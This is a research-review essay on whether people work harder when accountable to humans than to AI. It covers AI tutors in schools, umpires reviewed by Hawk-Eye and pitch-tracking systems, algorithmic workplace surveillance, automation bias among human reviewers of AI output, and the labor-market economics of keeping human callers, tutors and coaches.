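Khan agrees that students seldom used the tutor, and calls it "a non-event" for many of them in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compares it to walking into a class, sitting at the back and waiting for students to ask for help: "Some will; most won't." The comparison implies that most students would also have ignored a human tutor who waited to be asked.

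Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. Khan Academy has redesigned the tutor to guide students through assignments and offer help without being asked. Partner districts began getting the new version after the Tennessee trial ended.

The trial gives an early hint of what the redesign might achieve. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically shortly after an exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent it a message, or in how many messages they sent once they started, so having to click to open the tutor was evidently not the main obstacle to using it. The full redesign could still do better, because a tutor that comments on a mistake is harder to ignore than an open chat window.

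### A person who encourages but does not teach

If students will work for a person but not for a machine, adding a person should increase how much they use an AI tutor, even if that person does no teaching. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tested this in two school districts. Children had scheduled time with an AI reading tutor and a target of at least two 30-minute sessions a week. The researchers randomly assigned some children to small groups with a human helper, whose job was to encourage them and keep them on track. The AI provided all the reading instruction.

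| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | After school, grades 1 to 5 | During school, grades 1 to 3 |
| Helpers | Program staff | Middle school students |
| Children with and without a helper | 84 and 90 | 36 and 145 |
| Minutes per week without a helper | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Stories read per week without a helper | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Extra stories with a helper | 0.20 (71% more) | 0.92 (80% more) |

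Helpers increased use of the AI tutor, even though a check-in at the start and a reflection at the end took up about half of each session. But use was so low to begin with that the increases were small. Over the whole program, having a helper added about 22 minutes of reading in District A and 98 minutes in District B. Reading scores did not improve, which is unsurprising after so little practice.

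This trial comes closer than any other school trial to testing accountability to a human. Both groups had the same AI tutor and time set aside to use it. The helper gave no reading lessons, whereas in most other comparisons the person also teaches.

However, the helpers did more than expect children to read. They asked how the children were doing, which could make them feel cared about. They fixed technical problems that could have kept a child from reading at all, however accountable the child felt. They also set norms for the group, so children may have read because the others were reading. Robinson and colleagues wanted to know whether time spent on the relationship was worth the lost reading time, and they could answer that by testing all of this help together. Testing which part worked would require more groups, such as one with a helper who only fixes technical problems and another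 with an adult who only asks each week what the child has read.

In District B, reading time rose by 85% and the number of stories read by 80%, so children with a helper read at about the same pace as the others but spent longer on the tutor. In District A, the number of stories rose more than reading time (71% compared with 46%), but the increase in time is uncertain. As with human coaches, much of the benefit may have come from getting people to take part more.

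Helpers did not reliably increase the share of children who ever used the tutor. About a third of the children with a helper in District A, and nearly half in District B, never used it. It seems more likely that many sessions never took place than that so many young children repeatedly refused while a helper sat with them. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, Robinson says the researchers don't know why children stayed away, and the article raises the possibility that teachers gave them other work. If they did, some of the low use reflects adults' decisions rather than how children felt toward an AI.

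### Practice as part of the school day

Students use software far more when an adult makes sure the sessions happen. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India, reported in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026). The students used ordinary Khan Academy exercises and videos, apparently without an AI tutor. All 83 schools had access to the website, and the researchers randomly chose 28 to get a supervisor whose only job was to make sure students used it.

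Practice rose from 7 minutes a week to 47, and after 31 weeks students in the supervised schools were 0.44 SD ahead in mathematics. The gain was 0.33 SD in a broader analysis that included schools with suspected cheating on the first test and five schools that gave up on the program. The main analysis leaves out more than half of the registered students because they didn't take both tests, but the share left out was similar in supervised and unsupervised schools.

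The supervisors made practice a fixed part of the timetable, dealt with internet failures, chose exercises, tracked progress and stopped students from playing games. They also helped run a campaign that gave medals and earphones to students who practiced every week. This package is even broader than the one in Robinson and colleagues' trials, so we can't tell from it how much students cared about the supervisor's opinion. But students did about 15 of the 37 extra minutes of weekly mathematics practice at home or after school hours, when they had less reason to fear that a supervisor would catch them playing. They may have practiced then because they expected the supervisor to check their records or because they wanted the earphones.

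Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, half the classes spent about half their lessons working with Google's Gemini model in a tutoring mode. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked through it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed it. The other classes had their usual lessons.

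The Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD more than the others, and 69% of their students reached the 12-hour target. Students who started out stronger gained more. About 97% of the messages were in conversations on the topic of the lesson, and only 5% were in conversations where students just wanted the answer.

These students took an AI tutor far more seriously than the students in Tennessee did, but not necessarily because they felt accountable to it. A teacher had set the task and would soon lead a discussion of it, and they shared a screen with a classmate. Gemini was also a much bigger change from their usual lessons than Khanmigo was for students who already had practice software.

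### University courses

University trials have produced conflicting results on whether AI tutors help. Liu and colleagues reported in October 2026 that access to an AI tutor lowered students' grades. In November, Li, Bray and colleagues found that AI improved exam results when instructors designed it for their own courses (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026).

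Li and colleagues' trial covered about 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics courses. They randomly chose which classes would introduce AI immediately and which would wait a term. Instructors built whatever they thought would help, including tutors for exam practice, coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers, and simulated clients for students to interview. Scores on exams that students took without AI rose by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

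The AI did not seem to make students work harder. Measures of engagement, such as attendance and completed homework, changed by −0.07 SD (−0.35 to 0.20). Those measures differed between courses and missed most studying outside class, so students could have put in extra effort that the researchers didn't see, but the trial provides no evidence that they did. Several instructors said some students used the AI a lot while others hardly used it.

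Li and colleagues think their results were better than those of earlier trials because instructors know their own students. They can't confirm this, because no class in their trial got a standard AI tutor that the instructor had not designed. Another possible explanation is that results depend on how students use AI. In an experiment by Gallegos with a course-specific AI assistant, advice on how to learn with the assistant raised final-exam scores by 0.21 SD.

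Accountability to people can have large effects at university, although these are also hard to separate from the effects of extra teaching. In *What's Old Is New*, Duchi, Hartog and Sun (2026) randomly assigned Stanford students in an introductory probability course either to have their homework graded as usual or to attend a weekly tutorial instead. Students attended the tutorials in groups of four. Each student solved a new version of a homework problem at the board, without notes, in front of a teaching assistant or professor, and did not know in advance which problem they would get. The tutor graded them on preparation and participation, not on whether they got the answer right.

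Tutorial students scored about 15 percentage points higher on the midterm and 11 points higher on the final. The study had only 66 students, so the true effects could be considerably smaller. The tutorials also gave students practice at explaining their work, and more time with an instructor for those who would have skipped the optional classes offered to everyone else. But the design addresses the problem of students getting an AI to write their homework, because they have to explain the work to a tutor and three classmates a few days later. An AI examiner could ask for the same kind of explanation, but the experiment doesn't show whether students would prepare as carefully for it.

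### Which trials included a human tutor

Unlike most of these trials, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI tutor with a human one. Students took a practice test for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, then spent an hour on a video call with a human tutor, typing to an AI tutor, or watching unrelated videos. The human and AI tutors were about equally effective. Students with an AI improved by 0.6 percentage points less than those with a human (90% confidence interval from 2.2 points less to 1.0 more), and by about 6 points more than those who watched videos.

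However, the study is weak evidence about motivation. An hour is too short to show whether students would come back. The researchers also excluded sessions that students did not finish or in which they made little effort, so the published averages would not show whether more students gave up on the AI than on the human.

Another well-known trial, at Harvard, compared an AI tutor with a group class led by an instructor, not with human tutors. The 194 physics students did better with the AI tutor, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). A student in a group can more easily avoid answering questions than one who is alone with a tutor.

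| Trial | What the researchers compared | Human-tutor comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Oreopoulos and Low (Tennessee) | Khan Academy with an AI tutor, and usual remedial sessions | No |
| Robinson and colleagues (two US districts) | AI tutor with and without a human helper | No, the helper did not teach reading |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues (India) | Practice software with and without a supervisor | No |
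| Google & Fab AI (Sierra Leone) | Lessons with and without an AI tutor | No |
| Li and colleagues (19 universities) | Courses with and without instructor-designed AI | No |
| Duchi and colleagues (Stanford) | Human-led tutorials and graded homework | No AI tutor |
| Harvard Gazette (Harvard) | AI tutor and a class with an instructor | No |
| Northcutt and colleagues (GRE) | AI tutor, human tutor and no tutor | Yes |
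| Eedi (British schools) | Messages from a teacher, and AI drafts that a teacher checked | Yes, but students couldn't tell which they had |

No trial here gave some students a human tutor and others an openly labelled AI tutor, then let them choose how much to use their tutor over a period of months.

### Weak obligation or ordinary reluctance

We don't have that comparison, but students mostly seem to treat AI tutors like other help that they could use and don't. The year before the Indian trial, only 44% of the 27,309 students registered on Khan Academy opened it even once. Oreopoulos and Low cite research showing that the median American user practices for only a few hours a year. Use of AI reading tutors is similarly low. In Utah, according to Jacobson, 249 of 8,036 children at risk of falling behind, or about 3%, used one called Amira for the recommended time. Khan Academy's exercises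 have no personality and require no social response, so students can't have neglected them because they felt no obligation to an AI.

Oreopoulos and Low attribute the low use of Khanmigo to familiar barriers. Getting help takes effort now while the benefits come later, students stick to their routines, and those who are struggling are the least likely to ask. An AI tutor removes some barriers because it is always available without an appointment. It should also reduce embarrassment, since some of Vu and colleagues' students said they could make mistakes in front of an AI without feeling judged. Students still rarely asked for help, which suggests that embarrassment was not the main barrier. Many may simply have wanted to get on to the next question, or not known what to ask.

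Ordinary reluctance therefore better explains most of the low use. But the results are also evidence against the idea that students will feel answerable to a tutor that talks. If they did, we would expect them to use it noticeably more than older software, and there is little sign that they do. Students also ignored Khanmigo about as often after January, when it began opening by itself, though most would find it awkward to ignore a teacher who sat down beside them and offered to help. When students did start a conversation after a mistake, they typically sent only three messages, which looks more like the low-effort politeness people show other computers than a sense of obligation.

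A school could test this by giving every student the same chat window. A teacher would answer half the students and an AI the other half, and students would be told which one they had. If students with the teacher also didn't ask for help after most of their mistakes, reluctance to seek help would be enough to explain the low use of AI tutors. If they asked much more often than students with the AI, reluctance alone would not explain it, although the researchers would have to check whether the teacher's answers were better.

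Khanmigo was also a poor test of accountability because it waited for students to come to it. A tutor that holds students to account would ask why they hadn't practiced. The closest example is an older chatbot, without generative AI, that messaged undergraduates in large courses. *Let's Chat*, by Meyer, Page and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment in which the chatbot's messages raised final grades and got more students to use support such as tutoring. Students may have responded because the messages were useful reminders, or because they seemed to come from course staff. Still, the experiment shows that a machine can get students to seek help if it contacts them first.

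## Workers supervised by AI and the human oversight of AI

Workers can't ignore an AI that checks their work as easily as students can ignore an AI tutor, because the employer using it controls their pay. The best field evidence comes from sports officials, whom a machine can overrule in front of a crowd. Officials make different decisions when this can happen, but that doesn't show they feel answerable to the machine. Much of the evidence on people who oversee AI also suggests that a human audience matters.

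### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

Hawk-Eye is a camera system that works out where a tennis ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimeters. From 2006, players at many top tournaments could challenge a limited number of calls, and Hawk-Eye decided whether the ball was in or out. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, compared umpires' initial calls with and without this kind of review. They could do so because seven earlier tournaments had used Hawk-Eye only for broadcasts and data. The study covers 698 men's matches. (David Almog also led the caption experiment.)

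Tennis umpires did not become careless once Hawk-Eye could correct their mistakes. Without review, they were wrong on about 14% of balls that landed within 100 mm of a line. With review, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

The mix of mistakes changed more clearly. Umpires had wrongly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed less than 20 mm outside the line, and this rose by 8.6 percentage points. Wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 mm inside the line, and by 7.7 points for the next 20 mm. This shift toward calling balls in was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but it was smaller and no longer significant when the researchers looked only at tournaments they had observed both with and without review (p = 0.15).

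Umpires had a reason to prefer wrong "in" calls to wrong "out" calls. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, and the players can't resume it after a successful challenge. The umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, which often angers the players and the crowd. A wrong "in" call lets play continue, and correcting it takes no such decision.

### What being overruled costs an umpire

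A February 2025 version of the paper estimated how much umpires disliked being overruled. In its model, paying attention takes effort but makes mistakes less likely. A correct call is worth 1 to the umpire, and an unchallenged mistake is worth 0. The researchers used umpires' accuracy before Hawk-Eye review to infer how much effort attention required. They assumed that this stayed the same after review began, so in the model, later changes in umpires' calls come from their feelings about being overruled.

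By this method, an umpire scored −0.37 instead of 0 when a wrong "out" call was overruled. This widened the gap between that mistake and a correct call from 1 to 1.37, so the researchers concluded that umpires cared 37% more about such mistakes. Being overruled on a wrong "in" call made no clear difference.

The 37% applies only to mistakes that players challenged, which the researchers put at 45% of wrong "out" calls. The model therefore implies an average increase of about 17% (0.45 × 0.37) across all wrong "out" calls.

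Even that figure is uncertain. The November 2026 version of the paper drops the estimate and reports that review corrected only 22% of wrong "out" calls. It also lists explanations that the data cannot distinguish from embarrassment, such as umpires learning from Hawk-Eye.

Learning could explain much of the change. People tend to see a moving ball as further along its path than it is, so umpires call too many balls out. If about half of the balls within 20 mm of the line landed in, the published figures imply that umpires without review miscalled about 25% of those just outside and 39% of those just inside. With review, the rates were about 34% and 35%, which is much the same change we would expect if umpires had simply learned to correct their bias.

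After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, umpires also became more likely to call close balls "in" for the rest of the match. The shift was 11.5 points larger than after a challenge that upheld an "out" call (p = 0.004), so it was not just a response to being reviewed. Either embarrassment or learning could produce this pattern too.

Even if embarrassment was the reason, the umpires may have been embarrassed in front of people, since the players and the crowd see each reversal immediately. The study didn't compare Hawk-Eye with a human official reviewing calls just as publicly, so it can't show whether being overruled by a machine feels different. The men's tour didn't use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires at the time, so fear for their careers is a less likely explanation.

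### Baseball umpires

In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge umpires' ball and strike calls. A camera system then makes the final decision, which everyone in the stadium can see. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4 million pitches from 2015 to 2026. Players won 54% of the 8,447 challenges they made between the start of the 2026 season and late August.

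In 2026, the area in which umpires called strikes moved closer to the system's strike zone than earlier trends would predict. But the league had also introduced a new definition of the zone, so umpires may have been following the new definition rather than trying to avoid reversals.

Umpires' reactions to individual reversals don't have this problem. After the system overturned a call, umpires adjusted their calls near the same edge of the zone, but the change did not consistently last into the next game. We would expect it to last if they had learned where the edge was. A brief change looks more like an attempt to avoid repeating a public mistake, though umpires could also have learned something and forgotten it. As in tennis, there was no comparison with human review.

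### When a machine replaces a coworker

Automation can also reduce accountability by removing the people who would have seen someone's work. *Peer effects in an automated world* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2023) found that people who worked with algorithms produced less than those who worked with humans, especially when the team shared its pay.

An earlier working paper, *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* (2019), describes the experiment in detail. The experiment had 192 human participants, who worked in lines of three. Each worker had 12 seconds to copy part of a colored pattern before passing it to the next. In some groups, a computer program the researchers called a robot took one of the three places. The robot was as productive as the average human and also made mistakes. Some people earned money for their own work, while others got a third of what their team produced.

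Having a robot in the line reduced each person's output by about 8 cents per five-minute round (p = 0.024), a small drop given that a perfect worker could produce about $3.70. But when people in the middle of the line shared pay with their team, they produced about 35 cents more if the next worker was a human rather than a robot. When they were paid only for their own work, the difference was about 5 cents and could easily have been due to chance.

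Generosity alone can't explain the 35 cents, because in both arrangements the person in the middle had one human teammate, who earned the same share of the output. The arrangements differed in whether that teammate came next and could see the work, so people seem to have cared about being seen to cost someone money. But the arrangements also differed in whether a human or a robot came before, and the comparison uses only 68 observations, many of them from the same people.

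These workers answered to a peer rather than a boss, but the results suggest that a company that automates part of a team may get less effort from the people who remain, even if the machine does the job as well as the worker it replaced.

### Surveillance and feedback from an algorithm

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) directly compares monitoring by humans and by algorithms. In two of its four experiments, people came up with ideas while either a human or an algorithm monitored and evaluated them. Those monitored by the algorithm performed worse and criticized the surveillance more. In the other two, people recalled being monitored or imagined working in a call center. They felt they had less autonomy under an algorithm and said they would be more likely to resist it.

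The two experiments that measured performance had only 157 and 117 participants. Feeling controlled may also hurt people's ability to come up with ideas more than it hurts routine work. The 814 people in the call center experiment only imagined the job, so their intentions to resist may not match what real employees would do. They were less inclined to resist an algorithm when it was meant to help them improve rather than evaluate them. This fits Mohr and colleagues' warning that monitoring can backfire if it feels controlling.

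Workers may object to what an algorithm leaves out rather than to its being a machine. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) argues that "decontextualization" is a key influence on whether online workers comply with algorithmic surveillance or resist it. For example, software may record that a worker was slow but not that the customer was confused. If missing context is the main problem, people should object just as much to a human manager who looks only at the numbers.

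In *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (2021), Siliang Tong and colleagues report a company field experiment that separated the quality of AI feedback from the effect of disclosing its source. The AI's feedback improved employees' performance, but telling employees that it came from an AI made them perform worse. Disclosure did less harm among people who had been at the company longer. This is stronger evidence that the source label matters at work than a study of an imagined call center. The drop in performance doesn't show that employees felt less accountable, because they may also have doubted the AI's advice or worried about their jobs.

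Algorithmic management may also affect how workers treat each other. Armin Granulo and colleagues found that people were less motivated to help others when algorithms rather than humans carried out management tasks (*Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation*, 2024). An employer that measures only individual output could easily miss this effect.

### People who check an AI's work

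People who monitor automated systems often rely on them too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They miss problems that the system doesn't flag and follow its advice even when better information contradicts it. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion that the effects of accountability depend on its form.

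A human partner may have a similar effect on people who use AI to write code. Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, had 20 computer science students solve programming problems alone with an AI, with a partner while each had their own AI, and with a partner and a shared AI that addressed them both. Students relied significantly less on AI-generated code when they had a partner, especially when they shared the AI. Some said they used the AI more responsibly because their partner could see what they were doing.

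However, students with a partner may need less of the AI's code because they can solve problems together that each would have taken to the AI alone. The difference between shared and personal AI is better evidence for accountability, because students had a partner in both cases. But a shared AI also gives partners more reason to discuss its suggestions. An experiment in which the partner could watch but not speak would better isolate the effect of being seen.

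### Calling an AI an employee

Calling an AI an employee rather than a tool may affect how closely managers check its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents. Some managers read that they had produced the documents themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the author was "ALEX-3," an AI employee they supervised, or "Alex," a human employee. The documents were the same for everyone.

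Overall, calling the author an AI employee rather than an AI tool had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It had effects only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organizational charts, about 23% of those in an initial survey. The table shows how the label changed the results, in points on a 100-point scale.

| | AI agents not on the company's chart | AI agents on the company's chart |
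|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Managers who asked for further review | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | +1.7 | +8.4 |

In companies with AI agents on the organizational chart, managers' accuracy score fell from 44 to about 37, a drop of 16%. The score combines the share of errors they found with the share of their corrections that were right. Accuracy did not fall in the same way when a human employee had supposedly done the work, so trust in a subordinate doesn't fully explain the drop.

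Wiles and colleagues interpret the results as a shift in accountability. Managers may treat an AI employee's mistakes as its own, although a company can't discipline an AI as it would a person. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a small subgroup. If 23% of the final sample worked at such companies, only about 60 saw each label. The increase in requests for further review is also ambiguous. The researchers paid managers to request it if they had found fewer than half of the errors, so some may have asked because they correctly sensed that they had done badly.

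Readers can easily miss that the effect was limited to this subgroup. BCG, the consulting firm where several of the researchers work, summarizes the study on a page about *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, an article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026). BCG writes that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee, but doesn't mention that the March 2026 draft found no such effect among managers as a whole.

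Other experiments suggest that working with an AI can make people feel more responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to imagine that a two-member team at a bank had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. People assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility (out of 100) to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another human, apparently because they saw the AI as having less autonomy. This held even when they imagined being that human.

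The two findings are compatible. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool. People may normally see an AI as something that follows orders, which leaves the human responsible. Giving the AI a job title and a place on the org chart could make it seem more independent, and so more acceptable to blame. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants had no work to check, so their answers don't show that people who feel more responsible for an AI's mistakes will catch more of them.

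### Rules that require a human

The European Union's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include many that recruit, evaluate or monitor workers. Companies that make these systems must help overseers stay aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for workplace systems.

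A separate law, the Platform Work Directive, covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions. Platforms may not punish the people who oversee their algorithms for overriding an algorithm's decision.

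That protection matters because reviewers who fear punishment for disagreeing with the software have a reason to approve whatever it suggests. But it doesn't give them a reason to look closely. A manager who approves every account closure after five seconds has still formally made each decision.

### Using AI to check the reviewers

An employer could use an AI to test whether reviewers are paying attention, for example by planting known errors in the work they check. None of the studies above tested this, so what follows is inference.

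Such a test could give reviewers a strong incentive even if they feel they owe the AI nothing. Suppose the AI plants five errors a week and reports anyone who misses at least three. It would report a careful reviewer, who misses 10% of errors, in about 1% of weeks, and a careless one, who misses 60%, in about 68% of weeks. Over four weeks, the chance of at least one report would be about 3% for the careful reviewer and 99% for the careless one. This works only if someone acts on the reports, so reviewers would really be answering to their employer, which uses the AI to check their work.

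Reviewers would probably adapt to whatever the AI counts. If it counts only missed errors, they can protect themselves by flagging everything. The AI would therefore also need to give them some work that it knows is correct, and count their false alarms. Almog and colleagues estimate that the change in tennis umpires' behavior under Hawk-Eye made review more valuable overall if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but less valuable if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call. An employer who checks medical or legal reviewers could face a similar problem, because a missed error and a false alarm can do very different amounts of harm.

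A worse design would have the AI grade reviewers by how often they agree with it. Reviewers would soon learn to guess its judgment, as Tetlock's subjects did with a partner whose politics they knew. If the grading AI misses the same errors as the AI whose work they check, a reviewer who catches one will appear to have made a mistake. Planted errors avoid part of this problem because the employer knows the right answer in advance, but they test only for mistakes someone has already thought of. When a reviewer and the AI disagree about anything else, another person would need to examine the evidence and decide which was right.

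## What human accountability means for the demand for labor

An employer can check its reviewers by planting errors, which takes very little human labor. In other cases, people may work harder, or pay more of what they owe, because they are dealing with a person. That justifies employing the person only if the extra effort or payment is worth more than the person's wages.

### The break-even point

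On cost alone, an employer should use a human when:

value of the extra effort or compliance > cost of the human − cost of the AI

A borrower who pays because the caller understood their problem is worth as much to the employer as one who pays out of obligation, so the employer doesn't need to know why people respond better to a human. The reason does affect how long the job will last. Better software can learn to understand borrowers' problems as well as a human caller does, but it may never make people feel that they owe it anything.

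In debt collection, the value of using a human caller is the extra share of the debt that the human recovers, multiplied by the size of the debt. Much of the cost is time on the phone, which depends less on the debt's size. Choi and colleagues estimate that in days 2 to 10 the Chinese lender paid its human callers 1.157 yuan per minute of calls, plus 0.0051 yuan for every yuan they collected.

The other figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose a human spends five minutes on each borrower and collects 60% of the debt, 2 percentage points more than an AI would, and that the AI costs nothing to run.

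| Yuan per debt | Debt of 100 yuan | Debt of 2,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Extra repayment | 2.0 | 40.0 |
| Pay for time on the phone | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Commission | 0.3 | 6.1 |
| Net gain from using a human | −4.1 | +28.1 |

With these figures, a human caller is worth using for debts above about 340 yuan ($48). If the human's advantage falls from 2 points to 1, the break-even debt rises to about 830 yuan. Below 0.3 points, no debt is large enough, because the commission alone exceeds the extra repayment. If callers earned ten times as much per minute, as they might in a richer country, a human with a 2-point advantage would be worth using only for debts above about 3,400 yuan ($480).

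### What the lender gained from human callers

The lender's actual results follow a similar pattern. On debts with around 300 yuan of principal remaining, humans still collected slightly more than the AI after subtracting their pay, but after about eight months the difference could have been due to chance.

In the randomized experiment on larger debts, starting with four days of AI calls eventually made no clear difference to what the lender collected, after subtracting workers' pay, if every debt counted equally. When Choi and colleagues gave larger debts more weight, starting with AI cost the lender 0.39% of the overdue amount after a year (p = 0.033), or about 4 yuan per 1,000 yuan overdue. Using AI throughout would probably have cost more.

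A loss of 4 yuan per 1,000 is small enough that other costs could reverse it. The estimate leaves out recruitment, training, management and pensions for more than 2,000 callers, and counting these would favor the AI. It also leaves out the cost of developing the software and the later payments that borrowers first called by an AI were more likely to miss, which would favor human callers.

Collecting gets more expensive as debts age. Callers' pay came to about 1% of what they collected in days 2 to 10 and about 10% in days 61 to 90. Outside agencies received 28.8% of what they collected between days 91 and 180. Many early payers would have paid whoever called, so the low percentage for early calls doesn't show that human callers are a bargain. To judge that, the lender needs to know how much extra money a human brings in.

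Improvements in the AI also reduced what humans could add. Humans who took over from the fourth version of the software on day 6 collected 1.9 percentage points less that day than those who took over from the first. This was probably because the better AI had already collected from the borrowers who were easiest to persuade. By the end of the day, the fourth version's 3-point lead in total collections had shrunk to a difference that could have been due to chance.

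Choi and colleagues interpret this as displacement, because the AI did work that humans would otherwise have done and didn't make them more productive. They measured collections rather than employment, so we don't know whether the lender needed fewer callers. But callers earn part of their pay in commission, so those who take over harder cases could earn less even if they keep their jobs.

### Grading, tutoring and coaching

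Human judges look much less affordable in the caption experiment. Almog and colleagues paid $11.67 for ChatGPT to grade every caption, and a researcher spent about a day writing and running the program. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. The caption writers earned about $2,900 in total, less than half of what the students earned.

Paying even one graduate student to judge the captions would have cost about 52 cents per caption, compared with 70 cents to have a caption written. Human judging seemed to reduce the share of captions with pasted text by 9.7 percentage points, so a company would pay more than $5 for each pasted caption it prevented. Replacing the caption would cost less.

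A company may not need a human to read everything, though. Accountability depends on expectations, so writers might take just as much care if they expect a person to read only a random tenth of the captions, which would cost about $216 with one grader. None of the experiments tested this, and writers might treat a 10% chance of a human reader as no reader. If it works, employers could need only a little human grading even if people care a great deal about human judgment.

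In tutoring, the difference in cost for the same gain in achievement is even larger. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that Khan Academy with Khanmigo costs roughly $15 per student per year, compared with several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring. They also cite reviews in which tutoring programs raised achievement by about 0.3 SD on average. If human tutoring costs $3,000 (an assumed figure), each 0.1 SD costs about $1,000, compared with about $19 for Khan Academy with Khanmigo, based on its gain of 0.08 SD.

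But a school can't buy four subscriptions for the same student and get four times the gain. If a student needs to catch up by 0.3 SD, the cheap program may not be enough, however much the school spends on it. The $15 also leaves out the pay of the teacher or specialist who ran each session, which the school was already covering. If students practice only because that adult is in the room, the AI program depends on human labor that its price doesn't include.

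Coaching customers also have to decide whether a human is worth paying extra for. Over three months, HealthifyMe customers who had a human coach as well as the AI lost about 2 pounds more than those who had only the AI. If the human coach added $60 to the total price (an assumed figure) and caused the whole difference, each extra pound lost would cost about $30.

People don't seem willing to pay much for AI help. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the median amount people would pay per month was $8.99 for workplace support, $5 for learning or physical health, and $2 for mental health and emotional support. At $5 a month, an AI coach brings in $15 over three months, which would buy very little of a human coach's time. A company charging that price can include human coaches only if each one serves very many customers. The low figure for emotional support might mean that people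 want it from a person, or only that they can already get it from a free chatbot.

### The kind of work that remains

Even where a human is worth paying for, the work may not need much skill. In one of the two school districts that Robinson and colleagues studied, the helpers who got children to use the AI reading tutor more were middle school students. The schools chose them because they did well in English and had a free period. They received standard training and worked with groups of two to five children.

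Hiring adults to get the same result would have been expensive. If a school paid $20 an hour for a helper who saw four children at a time, for two half-hour sessions a week over 22 weeks, it would spend $110 per child. The helpers in that district added about 98 minutes of reading per child over the program, so each extra hour would cost about $67. Reading scores didn't improve. Middle school students cost the school much less, though they give up time they could spend on their own work.

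Some other evidence concerns jobs that combine AI teaching with human encouragement. Robinson and colleagues cite two studies in which support from online human tutors generally got students to use an AI tutor more and complete more tasks (Gurung and colleagues, 2025; Thomas and colleagues, 2024). Oreopoulos and Low cite work on programs that alternate human tutoring with practice software, which may keep most of the benefit of tutoring at a lower cost (Bhatt and colleagues, 2024). These jobs could employ many people, since one tutor can serve more students.

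AI may also make experience less valuable in these jobs. Oreopoulos and Low describe a study by Wang and colleagues (2025) that gave human tutors suggestions from a language model as they worked. Students' mastery of topics rose by 4 percentage points, and the least experienced tutors gained the most. If more people can do the job well, employers have less reason to pay high wages. But in Mohr and colleagues' model of supportive accountability, a coach must seem expert as well as caring, and people may not feel answerable to someone who only reads out what the software suggests.

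Being hard to replace doesn't guarantee good pay. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) points out that women, migrants and people on lower incomes do a disproportionate share of care work. Customers may come to pay more for human care without the extra money reaching the people who now provide it.

The same paper predicts firmer demand for people who take legal responsibility for decisions, because regulations often require a licensed human even when an AI does the work. These workers are accountable for what the AI does, whereas a coach or debt collector is someone other people are accountable to. *What will remain for people to do* similarly argues that some tasks have "moral limits," because people think a human should exercise moral judgment in them. Such rules create demand for labor whether or not anyone works harder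 for a human, but they may not create much, since one person can sign off on many decisions.

### The case that relational work will stay valuable

Some economists expect human contact to become a larger part of the economy as AI makes other things cheap. Imas's *What will be scarce?* describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. The argument starts from farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the rest of their money on other things.

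Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), who attribute more than 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. Richer households already spend a larger share of their money on things like restaurants, entertainment and education. If AI makes people richer, Imas expects their spending to shift further toward these.

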